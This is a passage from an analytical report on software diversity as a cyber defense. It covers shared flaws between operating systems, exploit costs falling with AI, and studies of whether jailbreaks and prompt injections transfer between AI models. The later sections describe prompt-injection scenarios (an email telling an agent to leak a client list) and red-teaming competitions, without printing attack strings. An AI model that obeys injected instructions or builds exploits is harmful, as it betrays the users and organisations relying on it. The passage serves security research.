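| Average share of machines lost, exploits and passwords | 10% | 10% |

If a worm cannot spread through passwords and can exploit only one of the five variants, just 20% of the machines are vulnerable, which is slightly too few for it to spread. It needs at least two exploitable variants, so diversity makes outbreaks rarer and smaller. If the worm can also use passwords, one exploitable variant is enough. Outbreaks are then four times as likely as in the monoculture, and although most infect only about a fifth of the machines, the average loss is no lower. Diversity no longer breaks the chain of infection, but it still reduces the risk of losing every machine.

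These numbers hold only if the variants' flaws are independent. If one exploit often worked on several variants, total loss would be much more likely than 1 in 100,000.

In *Quantitative Analysis of Active Cyber Defenses Based on Temporal Platform Diversity*, Carter, Okhravi and Riordan (2014) found a similar conflict in a different kind of diversity. The defense they studied moves one running application between several operating systems instead of giving each machine a different system. The attacker has exploits for some of the systems, and the defender doesn't know which. Moving the application helped against attackers who needed to keep control for some time, but hurt against those who needed only one quick success.

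In one of the paper's examples, the defender has five systems, three of which the attacker can exploit, and the attacker wins by controlling the application more than half the time. If the defender uses all five equally, the attacker always wins. If the defender picks two at random and alternates between them, the attacker wins only if both are exploitable, which happens 30% of the time. The other results in this table can be calculated the same way.

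| Systems in use | Attacker gets in at least once | Attacker has control more than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% |
| 3 | 100% | 70% |
| 4 | 100% | 40% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Each added system raises the chance of at least one break-in, until a break-in is certain. The chance of losing control most of the time rises and falls as systems are added, because with an even number the attacker can end up with exactly half, which is not enough to win. More diversity can therefore be worse even for a defender who worries only about lasting control. The best number of variants depends on what counts as a loss.

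### What simulated networks add

The arithmetic treats each machine as a single target, but a real computer runs many programs, and a flaw in one can give an attacker access to the others. In *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) simulated a company network of 2,003 computers in more detail. It had a web server, an email server, a database server and ten subnets of 200 computers each. Each computer in the subnets ran a browser, an email client, a file-sharing program and a word processor on top of an operating system and its libraries of shared code.

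In most of the experiments, each implementation of a program had a 20% chance of containing a flaw. The results are averages over 100 runs and give the share of applications and operating systems that the attacker took over, not the share of machines.

In the study, when each program had ten versions instead of one, an attacker with an exploit for every flaw still took over about the same share of the network but needed almost ten times as many exploits. Whether this protects anybody depends on how much the additional exploits cost.

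Ten variants save nothing on average, for the same reason as in the calculation with five variants. A single implementation with a 20% chance of a flaw puts all its users at risk 20% of the time, while many such implementations put about 20% of users at risk every time, so the average is the same. In the simulation, damage rose gradually with ten variants as the attacker gained exploits, but it rose in sudden jumps in the monoculture, because one new exploit could open a large part of the network.

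In another experiment, the attacker had two exploits for each program, and adding variants brought no significant benefit until there were more than ten. This differs from *m*/*N*, which falls with every new variant, because the formula assumes that every variant has a flaw and here only one in five did. Ten variants included about two flawed ones, and the attacker could exploit both. With 100 variants, about 20 were flawed, but the attacker could still exploit only two of them.

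With more than ten variants, two exploits can reach roughly 2/*N* of hosts, where *N* is the number of variants. That share falls from 10% with 20 variants to about 3% with 60, but only to 2% with 100. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the benefit grew faster between 20 and 60 variants than between 60 and 100. No firm has 60 independently written operating systems to choose from, so only automatic methods such as memory randomization could produce this much diversity.

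The quality of the variants mattered as much as their number. Against an attacker with every exploit, a diverse network whose programs each had a 20% chance of a flaw suffered 1.5 times as much damage as a monoculture whose programs had a 10% chance. This is a realistic danger because a company that pays for several versions of a program has less to spend on each. Adding an existing product carries the same risk. In one simulation, switching half of the computers to an operating system that was twice as likely to be flawed raised the share of applications the attacker took over from 37% to 45%.

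The paper also reports that diversity at all three levels (applications, libraries and operating systems) reduced the damage by 39%. However, diversified programs in this experiment had a 10% chance of a flaw, compared with 20% for all others. The lower flaw rate probably accounts for most or all of the reduction, because the attacker had every exploit, and extra variants of equal quality made no difference against such an attacker.

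A linear formula was fitted to 568 simulated cases to compare the influence of the factors, each scaled from 0 to 1. For compromised applications, the fraction of flaws that the attacker could exploit had a weight of 0.73, while the number of variants had a weight of only −0.14. Depriving attackers of exploits, for example by patching quickly, therefore did much more to protect applications than adding variants within the range tested.

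The simulation doesn't include stolen passwords or insider attacks. An attacker always needs a software flaw to move to another computer, so the results support the part of the arithmetic that deals with exploits but don't test the password floor. The simulation also uses randomly generated connections between programs, for lack of data from a real company.

A later simulation shows how much the chain of infection matters. In *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity*, Chen, Cam and Xu (2021) modeled their network on the connections among 6,325 users of the social media services Twitter and Friendfeed. Each user's computer had an operating system and a program for one or both services. In most of the experiments, the operating system and the two service programs each came in ten variants. Every variant had a different flaw, so an attacker needed 30 exploits to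 attack them all.

With one exploit for each program, the attacker took over only about 1% of the computers. The formula would give at least 10%, but the attacker couldn't reach most of those computers because the ones in between ran other variants. Even with only three variants of each program, such an attacker never took over a third of the network, although every variant was flawed.

An attacker with exploits for half of the variants was much harder to stop. Fixed diversity delayed the loss of a third of the computers by only ten steps in a 500-step simulation. When the defender also replaced the software on any computer that appeared to be under attack, the delay was 412 steps, even though the detector missed 10% of attacks and raised false alarms 10% of the time. In that case, the variants were useful mainly because they gave the defender different software to install.

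The placement of variants also mattered. Giving neighboring computers different variants, starting with the best-connected ones, delayed the attacker almost twice as long on average as random placement did, with the same software and the same number of variants. Conficker's success inside subnets of similar machines also suggests that grouping similar machines helps a worm spread. A firm that already runs several systems could gain some protection just by mixing them within departments instead of giving each department its own.

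## How often do different systems share a flaw, and what does one more exploit cost?

Splitting a network among ten variants helps only if one exploit doesn't work on several of them and the other nine exploits are hard to get. Calculations so far have mostly assumed that variants don't share flaws, and have ignored the price of exploits. When Chen and colleagues gave each program ten versions, their simulated attacker needed almost ten times as many exploits. That is a serious obstacle at $100,000 per exploit but a minor one at $1,000.

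### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers who build safety-critical software faced the question of shared flaws early. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system accepts the majority's answer. Airbus used two separately written programs in the flap controls of its A310. The method relies on the versions failing independently, so that two are rarely wrong on the same input.

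In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a single set used for all versions could have filtered out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested version.

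Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. Given their failure rates, two or more would have been wrong together on about 126 of the million tests if they had failed independently. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. Using two universities did not prevent shared failures, since one program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times.

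About half of the 45 faults in the programs appeared in more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers after rounding. Others handled only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, that three points on a line can form. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

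The experiment's data show a large benefit from diversity, although it is often remembered as evidence against it. On average, a version failed 702 of the million tests. With three versions chosen at random, two or more would have failed together on about 37 tests, so a majority vote would have been about 19 times as reliable as a single program. If the versions had failed independently, there would have been about one such failure.

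Random tests understate the risk from an attacker, who would look for inputs on which several versions fail and use only those. But programs that share a mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but only eight tests made more than one of them fail. An attacker might therefore need a separate exploit for each program even though they have the same flaw. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, so the exact figures don't carry over to an operating system.

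N-version programming was expensive, so it was mostly used in safety-critical work. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have started generating many versions from one specification. If a single model writes them all, the versions could easily share more mistakes than programs written by 27 students.

### Flaws that operating systems share

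For commercial products, researchers can count shared flaws in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog that lists the products each flaw affects. In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) used it to compare 11 server operating systems across 2,270 flaws from 1994 to 2011. Some of the pairs they compared are below. Debian and Red Hat are versions of Linux, and OpenBSD and FreeBSD both descend from Berkeley Unix.

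| Pair | Flaws in the first | Flaws in the second | Flaws in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Server 2003 and 2008 | 560 | 334 | 282 |
| Debian and Red Hat | 213 | 444 | 66 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 | 279 | 57 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 426 | 444 | 17 |
| Solaris and Windows 2000 | 426 | 495 | 10 |
| Red Hat and Windows Server 2003 | 444 | 560 | 2 |
| Debian and Windows Server 2008 | 213 | 334 | 0 |

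Systems with a common ancestor share many flaws, and unrelated ones share very few. Windows Server 2003 had 84% of the flaws in Windows Server 2008, but less than 1% of those in Red Hat. On servers without extra applications, only seven remotely exploitable flaws affected four or more of the 11 systems studied.

*From Analysing Operating System Vulnerabilities to Designing Multiversion Intrusion-Tolerant Architectures* (Gorbenko, Romanovsky and colleagues, 2019) gives a newer count of shared flaws, covering six operating systems from 2012 to 2017. Windows shared no flaws with the other five, and macOS shared none with Solaris. Three versions of Linux, from Ubuntu, Red Hat and Novell, shared 85 flaws. Ubuntu and Novell alone shared 330, about four-fifths of all the flaws in Novell's system.

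Gorbenko and colleagues suspect that the earlier study missed many flaws that Linux systems share, because the database lists the Linux kernel, the core of the system, as a separate product. The figures for Debian and Red Hat are therefore probably too low. Both counts also include only reported flaws. An error in the other direction is also possible, because Garcia and colleagues made what they call a pessimistic assumption, that one exploit works on every system with a given flaw.

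A new version of a product shares most of its flaws with older versions. Of 63 flaws in macOS 10.13, 62 were also in version 10.8, from 2012. Windows Server 2016 shared 123 of its 165 flaws with Windows Server 2012. Running different versions therefore gives little protection against a flaw that nobody has patched yet.

*The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) cites studies that also found very few common failures among database and web servers. So it looks reasonable to assume that Windows and Linux have nearly independent flaws, but not that two versions of Linux do.

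The newer study also measures the conflict between preventing any break-in and preventing total loss. For a service that runs on all three Linux systems at once, it counts the flaws an attacker could use over the network. It finds 24 flaws that could stop all three copies, compared with 145 that could stop a service running only on Novell's system. But 577 could expose confidential data on at least one copy, compared with 99 for Novell alone.

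### One component or protocol in many products

A shared component can bring many of the same flaws into different products. Of the 245 flaws that Ubuntu shared with Novell but not with Red Hat, Gorbenko and colleagues traced 242 to the Linux kernel. Ubuntu and Novell used similar kernel versions, 3.2 and 3.0. Red Hat used the older 2.6.32 and shared only 121 flaws with Novell.

Common standards can also have flaws, as Birman and Schneider warned. TCP, the protocol that manages most internet connections, had a weakness that affected six of the 11 systems in the older study, including OpenBSD and three versions of Windows. Another weakness, in the system that translates website names into addresses, affected three versions of Linux and two of Windows. The TCP weakness only let attackers make a machine unavailable, not control it, so a worm could not have used it to spread.

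Shared flaws look more common when counted by vendor instead of by operating system. Garcia and colleagues cite Rajnovic's analysis of 2,356 US government vulnerability notes from 2000 to 2010, which found that 21% affected more than one vendor. That figure includes flaws in applications and other components that many companies build into their products.

Shared cryptography creates the same problem, since two machines can exchange encrypted data only if they use the same algorithm. On December 5, 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a Windows PC and a Linux server that use an affected algorithm both have the weakness, even if they share no code.

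The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders can't tell which products are affected. They said the public faces no immediate threat, and urged a faster move to the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics. That is diversity of mechanism in Geer's sense, but if everyone adopts the new standards, they will all share any weakness in them. The companies had disclosed more about earlier, less serious findings. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of the AES cipher, but neither attack affected systems in use.

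### The attacker's budget

If no two variants share a flaw, an attacker needs *k* exploits to reach *k* of them, at *k* times the price of one. Correlated flaws, which different systems share more often than they would by chance, reduce the number of exploits needed.

In the earlier network with ten equally common variants, a worm that could reach every machine would have a reproduction number of 5. Suppose each exploit costs $1,000, close to two prices from November 2026 described in the next part. In the first case, each exploit works on only one variant. In the second, it also has a 30% chance of working on each of the others, roughly the share of Debian's flaws that Red Hat also had. In both cases, the attacker always buys the next exploit for a variant still out of reach.

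| Exploits | Cost | Reachable, no shared flaws | *R* | Reachable, 30% shared | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 10% | 0.5 | 37% | 1.9 |
| 2 | $2,000 | 20% | 1.0 | 63% | 3.1 |
| 3 | $3,000 | 30% | 1.5 | 81% | 4.1 |

If the ten variants share no flaws, an attacker needs three exploits to start an outbreak and all ten, costing $10,000, to reach every machine. Shared flaws reduce this to one exploit for an outbreak and an average of four or five, costing about $4,500, to reach every machine. Ten related variants therefore protect less well than five unrelated ones would.

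The price of an exploit matters even more. An outbreak among unrelated variants that needs three exploits would cost $3,000 at $1,000 per exploit, but $300,000 at $100,000 per exploit, which most criminals could not or would not pay.

An exploit is also a fixed cost, because copying it is free. If a $1,000 exploit works on one of ten equally common variants, it can compromise 100,000 machines in a population of a million, at a cent each, but only 100 in a firm with 1,000 machines, at $10 each. Diversity therefore discourages an attacker with one small target more than an attacker who can use each exploit across the internet.

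### How far has AI lowered the price?

The clearest evidence of change comes from tests that gave successive models the same task. In April 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which its models tried to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 181 times. Both worked on the engine separately from the rest of the browser, which has further protections.

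The *ExploitGym* benchmark covers a wider range of software. It tests whether AI agents can write working exploits for 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and Google's JavaScript engine V8. For each flaw, the agent is given an input that triggers it. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). The models still had some success with widely used defenses switched on. Both models failed on most of the flaws, but an attacker can choose which flaws to work on and needs only the exploits that work.

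By November, a system had found and confirmed 948 flaws in Linux in one run and written patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million in model use, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that the agents used an unreleased model and built working exploits for all 948, at about $1,280 each. All are local flaws that give full control to somebody who can already run programs on the machine. A worm would still need another way in, so a complete attack would cost more. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, adds that people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public.

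Attackers can't use OpenAI's unreleased model, but they don't seem to need it. Lee (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, tested the open-weight model GLM 5.3 in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. Firefox's developers publish fixes to the source code before the update reaches users. GLM 5.3 used those fixes to build working exploits against six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, though the victim had to click once.

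This partly confirms an April forecast by the security executive Alex Stamos, who told Platformer in *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would catch up with the leading ones at finding bugs in about six months. The Firefox test started from flaws the developers had already found and fixed, so it shows that such models can build exploits but not that they can find new flaws equally well.

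Finding flaws has also become cheaper, at least in one example. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test of generally available models on a serious V8 flaw that was not in their training data. One early attempt took 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. A model found it for $43 in July, and another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24 in September. Xint sells automated security testing and chose the example, and the price does not include building an exploit. Still, it is hard to explain an eighty-fold drop in cost, from a failed attempt to a successful one, by the choice of example alone.

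Governments have mostly issued warnings. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) reports a joint statement in June in which intelligence agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said AI might be able to overwhelm the defenses of businesses and governments within months. This was a forecast, so measurements from laboratories and researchers are better evidence of what an exploit costs.

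These results suggest that $1,000 is a plausible price in late 2026 for an exploit against well-studied software if the attacker can start from a published patch. An exploit for a new flaw that lets a worm in over the network, without a click or an existing account, probably costs more. But host diversity has lost much of its value as a defense where it relied on attackers being unable to afford a second or third exploit.

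### Do cheap exploits help attackers more than defenders?

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. OpenAI's run produced a patch for each of the 948 flaws, and the company reports that Linux maintainers are repairing them quickly. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how engineers at the security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a lab for fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Building the lab took less than a day, and the engineers estimated that it would have taken at least several weeks by hand.

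Like an exploit, a patch has to be written only once. It can then protect every machine that runs the software against every attacker who knows the flaw. If flaws were few and owners installed patches immediately, making flaws easier to find would favor defenders. But OpenAI found that stronger models find more flaws, so there is no sign yet that flaws are running out. And unlike an exploit, a patch does nothing for a machine until someone installs it there.

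Attackers benefit from that delay. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relays a programmer's account of AI agents finding a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, before the public patch existed. This undermines the usual open-source practice of keeping a flaw quiet while preparing the repair, since even a rumor may be enough to find it.

A real campaign in August shows how useful cheap exploits are to an attacker with many targets. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, summarizes an account of the campaign by the security company GreyNoise. One operator used a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack a print-management server through two flaws that had become public four days earlier. The agents started from an empty workspace and broke into their first target in less than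 four hours. They eventually compromised 395 organizations, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

Ezra and Zhang also relay Amazon's finding that attempts to exploit two flaws in PHP, a language many websites use, reached its decoy servers 12 hours before the patch was available, so even a diligent owner could not have patched in time. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that in an open letter that month, the two AI companies and more than 100 other organizations called for cyber defense to become an immediate priority for leaders.

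For now, the evidence suggests that attackers have the advantage between the first hint of a flaw and the installation of its patch, especially attackers who don't care whom they hit. Defenders may benefit in the longer run if their software has active maintainers and automatic updates. Old products that no longer receive patches also become easier to attack, but their owners don't benefit from flaws becoming easier to fix.

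Diversity still helped during the August campaign, because organizations with a different print server were not at risk from those two flaws. But every additional variant has its own flaws and patching delays. Suppose each variant has a known, unpatched flaw 5% of the time, or about 18 days a year, and that exploits are now cheap enough for somebody to use every one. A firm with ten unrelated variants would have at least one open to attack 40% of the time. Installing patches twice as fast would cut that to about 22%. Using five variants instead of ten would reduce it almost as much, but each flaw would then expose twice as many machines.

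## Do attacks on one AI model also work on models from other providers?

Attacks on one AI model often work on models from other companies, but the success rate depends on the two models and the type of attack. In tests from 2025 and 2026, it ranged from 0% to more than 80%. Attacks that defeat a resistant model often work on weaker ones, but the reverse is rare. By comparison, unrelated operating systems shared very few flaws.

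### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Companies train their language models to follow rules, such as refusing to help with crimes. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its rules, and the attacker is usually the user. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the user is usually the victim.

Suppose an employee in the example office asks an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as an email account, to summarize the morning's messages. One message contains an instruction to send the client list to an outsider. If the agent obeys, the injection has succeeded. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that a model receives its operator's rules, the user's request and the text of the email as one continuous sequence, separated only by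 special markers. An instruction in the email can therefore look much like one from the user.

Any model that understands English can read a prompt injection written in English, whichever company made the model. Similarly, the command injections that RondoDox used against routers worked on any type of processor because they were text. Transfer tests measure whether a model also follows the injected instructions.

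### How researchers test transfer

A typical test has four steps:

1. Researchers or volunteers develop attacks against one model, the source. They write them by hand or use a program that tries many variations.
2. The researchers keep the attacks that succeed.
3. They send those attacks, unchanged, to a second model, the target, in the same situation.
4. They decide which attacks succeeded there.

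The transfer rate is the share of attacks working on the source model that also work on the target model. If 50 attacks work on the source and 30 of them also work on the target, the transfer rate is 60%.

Scoring an attack is easy when it is meant to cause an action, such as sending an email, because a program can check whether the agent did it. Jailbreaks are harder to score because someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful, and researchers usually use another language model as the judge. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, warn that weak judges overestimate transfer because they count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful. The number of attempts also affects the results, because a model can respond differently to the same input each time.

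### A high transfer rate may only show that the target is weak

Suppose that researchers try the same 1,000 attacks on two models. Fifty work on the first model, and 30 of those 50 also work on the second. The meaning of this 60% transfer rate depends on how many of the 1,000 attacks work on the second model:

| | Weak second model | Strong second model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that work on the first model | 50 | 50 |
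| Of those, attacks that also work on the second | 30 (60%) | 30 (60%) |
| All attacks that work on the second model | 580 (58%) | 40 (4%) |
| Shared successes to expect if the failures were unrelated | 29 | 2 |
| Correlation between the two models' failures | 0.01 | 0.66 |

The weak model fails on 60% of the attacks that work on the first model, but it also fails on 58% of all attacks, so this is almost no evidence that the two share a weakness. The strong model also fails on 60% of the attacks that work on the first model, but on only 4% of all attacks, so it must share a weakness with the first model.

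The last row comes from a formula in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026). If two systems fail on shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same set of inputs, and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures, then both fail on a share *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). When *ρ* is zero, this is the product of the two failure rates.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured how much the target's own weakness can matter. They attacked seven safeguards around a single model and replayed the attacks on the others. Differences between targets accounted for 97.7% of the variation in transfer rates, while differences between the sources of the attacks accounted for 0.7%. The experiment did not compare providers, but it is a good reason to distrust a transfer rate reported without the target's ordinary failure rate. Most transfer studies replay only the attacks that worked on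 a source, so readers have to use other figures to compare the two rates.

### From image classifiers to chatbots

Researchers knew that attacks could transfer from one AI model to another before today's chatbots existed. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that small changes to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it, and that the same changed picture often fooled other classifiers. By 2016, Papernot and colleagues had turned this into a method for attacking systems whose inner workings were hidden. The attacker develops the attack on a substitute model and then uses it on the real one.

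In 2023, Zou and colleagues did the same with language models. They used open models to find strings of text that made a model more likely to comply when added to a harmful request. Some of these strings also worked on commercial chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that strings developed on the open model Vicuna increased harmful and useful answers by around 24% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2.

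Later researchers had mixed results. A 2024 paper by Meade, Patel and Reddy is titled *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, and Angell and colleagues call transfer between models "highly inconsistent". Gupta and colleagues developed text attacks on two open models at a time and tried them on 14 others. The success rate of a single attack ranged from 0% on some models to 100% on others.

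### The public competitions

The largest collections of attacks come from competitions in which volunteers win money for getting agents to misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models from eight companies, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded.

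The organizers then tried attacks found on one model against the others. Attacks that had worked on resistant models transferred best, and the weakest models were vulnerable to attacks found on almost any other model. Models from the same company tended to fail against the same attacks. Most attacks were tailored to one model and one task, but a few worked widely with small changes. One template succeeded in 45% to 58% of the tasks on three of Google's Gemini models, and in 33% on models from Cohere and Meta.

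*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to inject instructions into agents running on 13 models from nine companies. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in the reply. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

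The organizers selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on all 13 models and two others. Transfer went mostly one way:

| Attacks found on | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | (source) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | at least 12% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | more than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

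Comparing a transfer rate with the target's average failure rate helps show whether attacks transfer well or the target is simply weak. Of all the replayed attacks, 53% worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a transfer rate of 25–64% from Qwen to weak models like these is unremarkable. By contrast, only 16% of all replayed attacks worked on Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, but at least 44% of those that had worked on Opus did.

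Transfer may run mostly one way because attacks differ in strength and models differ in resistance. An attack strong enough to work on Opus would then work on most other models, while one just strong enough to work on Qwen would fail on Opus. This would happen even if no two models were especially alike. Dziemian and colleagues also suggest that attacks that work on resistant models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Their data fit both explanations.

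The figures for Opus may also be inflated because participants could find an attack on an easy model and then adapt it for harder ones. Some of the 44 attacks on Opus may have started out as attacks on the models to which they later "transferred". The sample is also small, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes.

Other features of the test could make transfer look too low. The organizers ran each attack only once per model, and many attacks failed when repeated on the model where they had first worked. The repeat success rate was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models and lower for some others, so even an identical copy of a model would not have shown 100% transfer.

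The strongest sign of a shared weakness is a group of 63 nearly identical attacks by one participant, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can write such a template once and reuse it, like a worm's exploit.

Gray Swan wrote the paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which had models in the competition. Gray Swan had asked providers to switch off the separate filters that normally screen a model's inputs and outputs, so the results apply to the models and not the finished products. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026.

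### An attacker that carries over

Replaying a fixed text is a demanding test of whether an attack transfers, because a text that fails might work on the new target after a small change in wording. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish between whether the same input defeats two defenses and whether an attacker who can rewrite the input reaches the same goal past both. Such an attacker can succeed even when the same input doesn't defeat both defenses.

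Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this second kind of transfer in *Climbing the Hill*. They trained a small language model to write prompt injections, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra as its final training target. They then tested it, without further training, against six models it had not attacked before, in 560 test cases with up to ten attempts each.

| Target | Company | One attempt | Within ten attempts |
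|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (training target) | OpenAI | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with an added defense | Alibaba | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Z.AI | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 6.6% | 21.8% |

Without the training, the same small model succeeded in at most 0.2% of cases within ten attempts, so nearly all of this success came from the training. The trained model did better against three of the six new targets than against the one it had trained on, which again suggests that the target's resistance matters a great deal. But it succeeded in more than a fifth of cases even against Gemini 3.6 Flash, the most resistant of the six.

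*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) supports the view that jailbreak methods transfer well between models. It tested 30 published methods on ten models, and 20 of the methods succeeded at least half the time on six or more models.

### Fixed jailbreaks from open models

Open models are convenient for developing attacks because attackers can study them freely and make unlimited attempts. *JailBound* (2026) developed jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-14B and replayed them on other models. They succeeded 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1, 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 41% to 44% on two open models.

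Differences between companies were larger in *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which replayed 40 conversations from an open model. On GPT-5, 28 of the 40 (70%) produced an answer that scored at least 4 on a harm scale from 0 to 5, but far fewer did on two Claude models. Seven of the 40 got the highest score on GPT-5, so counting only those as successes would lower its transfer rate to 17.5%. Among the open models, attacks developed on stronger models often worked on smaller ones, as they did in the competitions.

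Some attacks contain no forbidden request. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) used ordinary-looking programming tasks that led models to write insecure code. The transfer rate was 61.1% from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-5.2 and between 25% and 45% for most other pairs. Tasks that relied on demands about how to write the code transferred much less often, at 5% to 16% from DeepSeek V3.2 to other models. The transfer rate between the same two models can therefore vary widely with the type of attack.

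### Attacks that did not carry over

The clearest cases of attacks failing on other models involve strings of seemingly random text that a program finds using a model's internal calculations. Hofer and colleagues developed such prompt injections on the small open model Qwen3-4B, kept those that worked, and tried them on seven other models. The injections succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on three larger Qwen models, less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

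How often attacks transfer depends partly on how well the target model resists attacks in general. Even the best attacks that Hofer and colleagues developed directly against GPT-5 succeeded only 4.7% of the time, so attacks transferred from other models were unlikely to do much better. They conclude that attacks on small open models do not transfer to the leading ones, but they tested transfer only with the random-looking strings, not with their readable attacks, which resemble what people wrote in the competitions.

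*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested attacks written by people and still found little transfer. Participants in a public contest tried to make a banking agent send money to the wrong person, and Uchibeke replayed their attacks on 14 models from eight companies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Participants made 2,809 attacks at the three levels where the agent could pay only approved recipients. When Uchibeke sent only the attacker's last message, ten of these attacks worked, each on only one model. When he replayed whole conversations, 73 worked on at least one model. Of those, 33 worked on one model, 28 on two, and none on more than five.

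When an attack worked on one model, it also worked on an average of 1.2 of the other 13, a transfer rate of about 9%. That rate is low, but few attacks worked at all. Only 130 of the 37,518 conversation replays succeeded, or 0.35%, so an attack that had worked on one model was about 27 times as likely as an average attack to work on another.

Most of the overlap probably comes from a single trick that uses one kind of forged evidence. 103 attempts used this trick and produced 111 of the 130 successes. Within this group, 7.7% of replays succeeded, close to the 9% transfer rate. Each version of the trick usually worked on only a few models, but together the versions worked on seven models from five companies. The trick never worked on the other seven models.

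The same study shows how a loose definition of success could exaggerate transfer. At one level, 809 of 1,293 attacks got all 14 models to make a payment, but always to a recipient the rules allowed. Counting every payment as a successful attack would have made it look as if most attacks worked on every model. Uchibeke's company makes a payment check that the study also tested, and the company would gain more from making the models look unreliable than from finding little transfer.

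### Why images seemed to be different

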